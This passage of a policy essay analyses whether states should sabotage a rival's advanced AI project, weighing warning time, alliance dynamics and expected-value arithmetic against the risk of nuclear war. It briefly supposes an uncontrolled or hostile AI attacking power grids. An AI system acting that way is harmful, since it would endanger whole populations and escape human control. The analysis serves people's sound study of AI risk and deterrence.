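Governments could also have much less warning. The crisis over North Korea's reactor lasted more than a year, and Gulf governments had several days to lobby Trump in January 2026. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to leave months to respond, but MIRI notes that others think it could move too fast to detect and respond to. If a government discovered a rival's progress late, it might have only days to decide. That would be too little time for a protector to build shelters for its ally, move missile defences there or agree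 on compensation, measures that might otherwise have won the ally's consent.

AI also weakens the link between distance and danger. China's bomb could reach Taiwan before it could reach the United States, so Taiwan had reason to want action sooner. A hostile AI that could break into power grids, however, would threaten Chicago as soon as it threatened Taipei. A neighbouring state would no longer face the weapon first, though it would still be the easiest place to hit with missiles. Unless it also feared invasion, it would have less reason to press for an attack and just as much reason to dread the retaliation.

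China is also far stronger than North Korea was in 1994 or Iran was in 2026. It can destroy American cities, so an American president would have to fear retaliation at home as well as against allies. Suppose an attack with 200 units at stake for each country also carries a 2% chance of a nuclear war in which each would lose 5,000. This adds an expected loss of 100 units, which turns the distant power's gain of 55 into a loss of 45. The distant power would then have reason not to attack even if its ally agreed.

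If uncontrolled AI would be as bad as nuclear war, a loss of 5,000 units, then an attack that lowers the project's chance of success by 0.3 is worth 1,500 units. That exceeds the expected losses of 105 for the distant power and 140 for the neighbour, so both should attack. But if MIRI is right that sabotage brings little more than delay, and the attack lowers that chance by only 0.01, it is worth just 50 units and neither should attack. Governments cannot reliably estimate any of these numbers, and a small difference in how well they expect sabotage to work could decide whether they risk a nuclear war.
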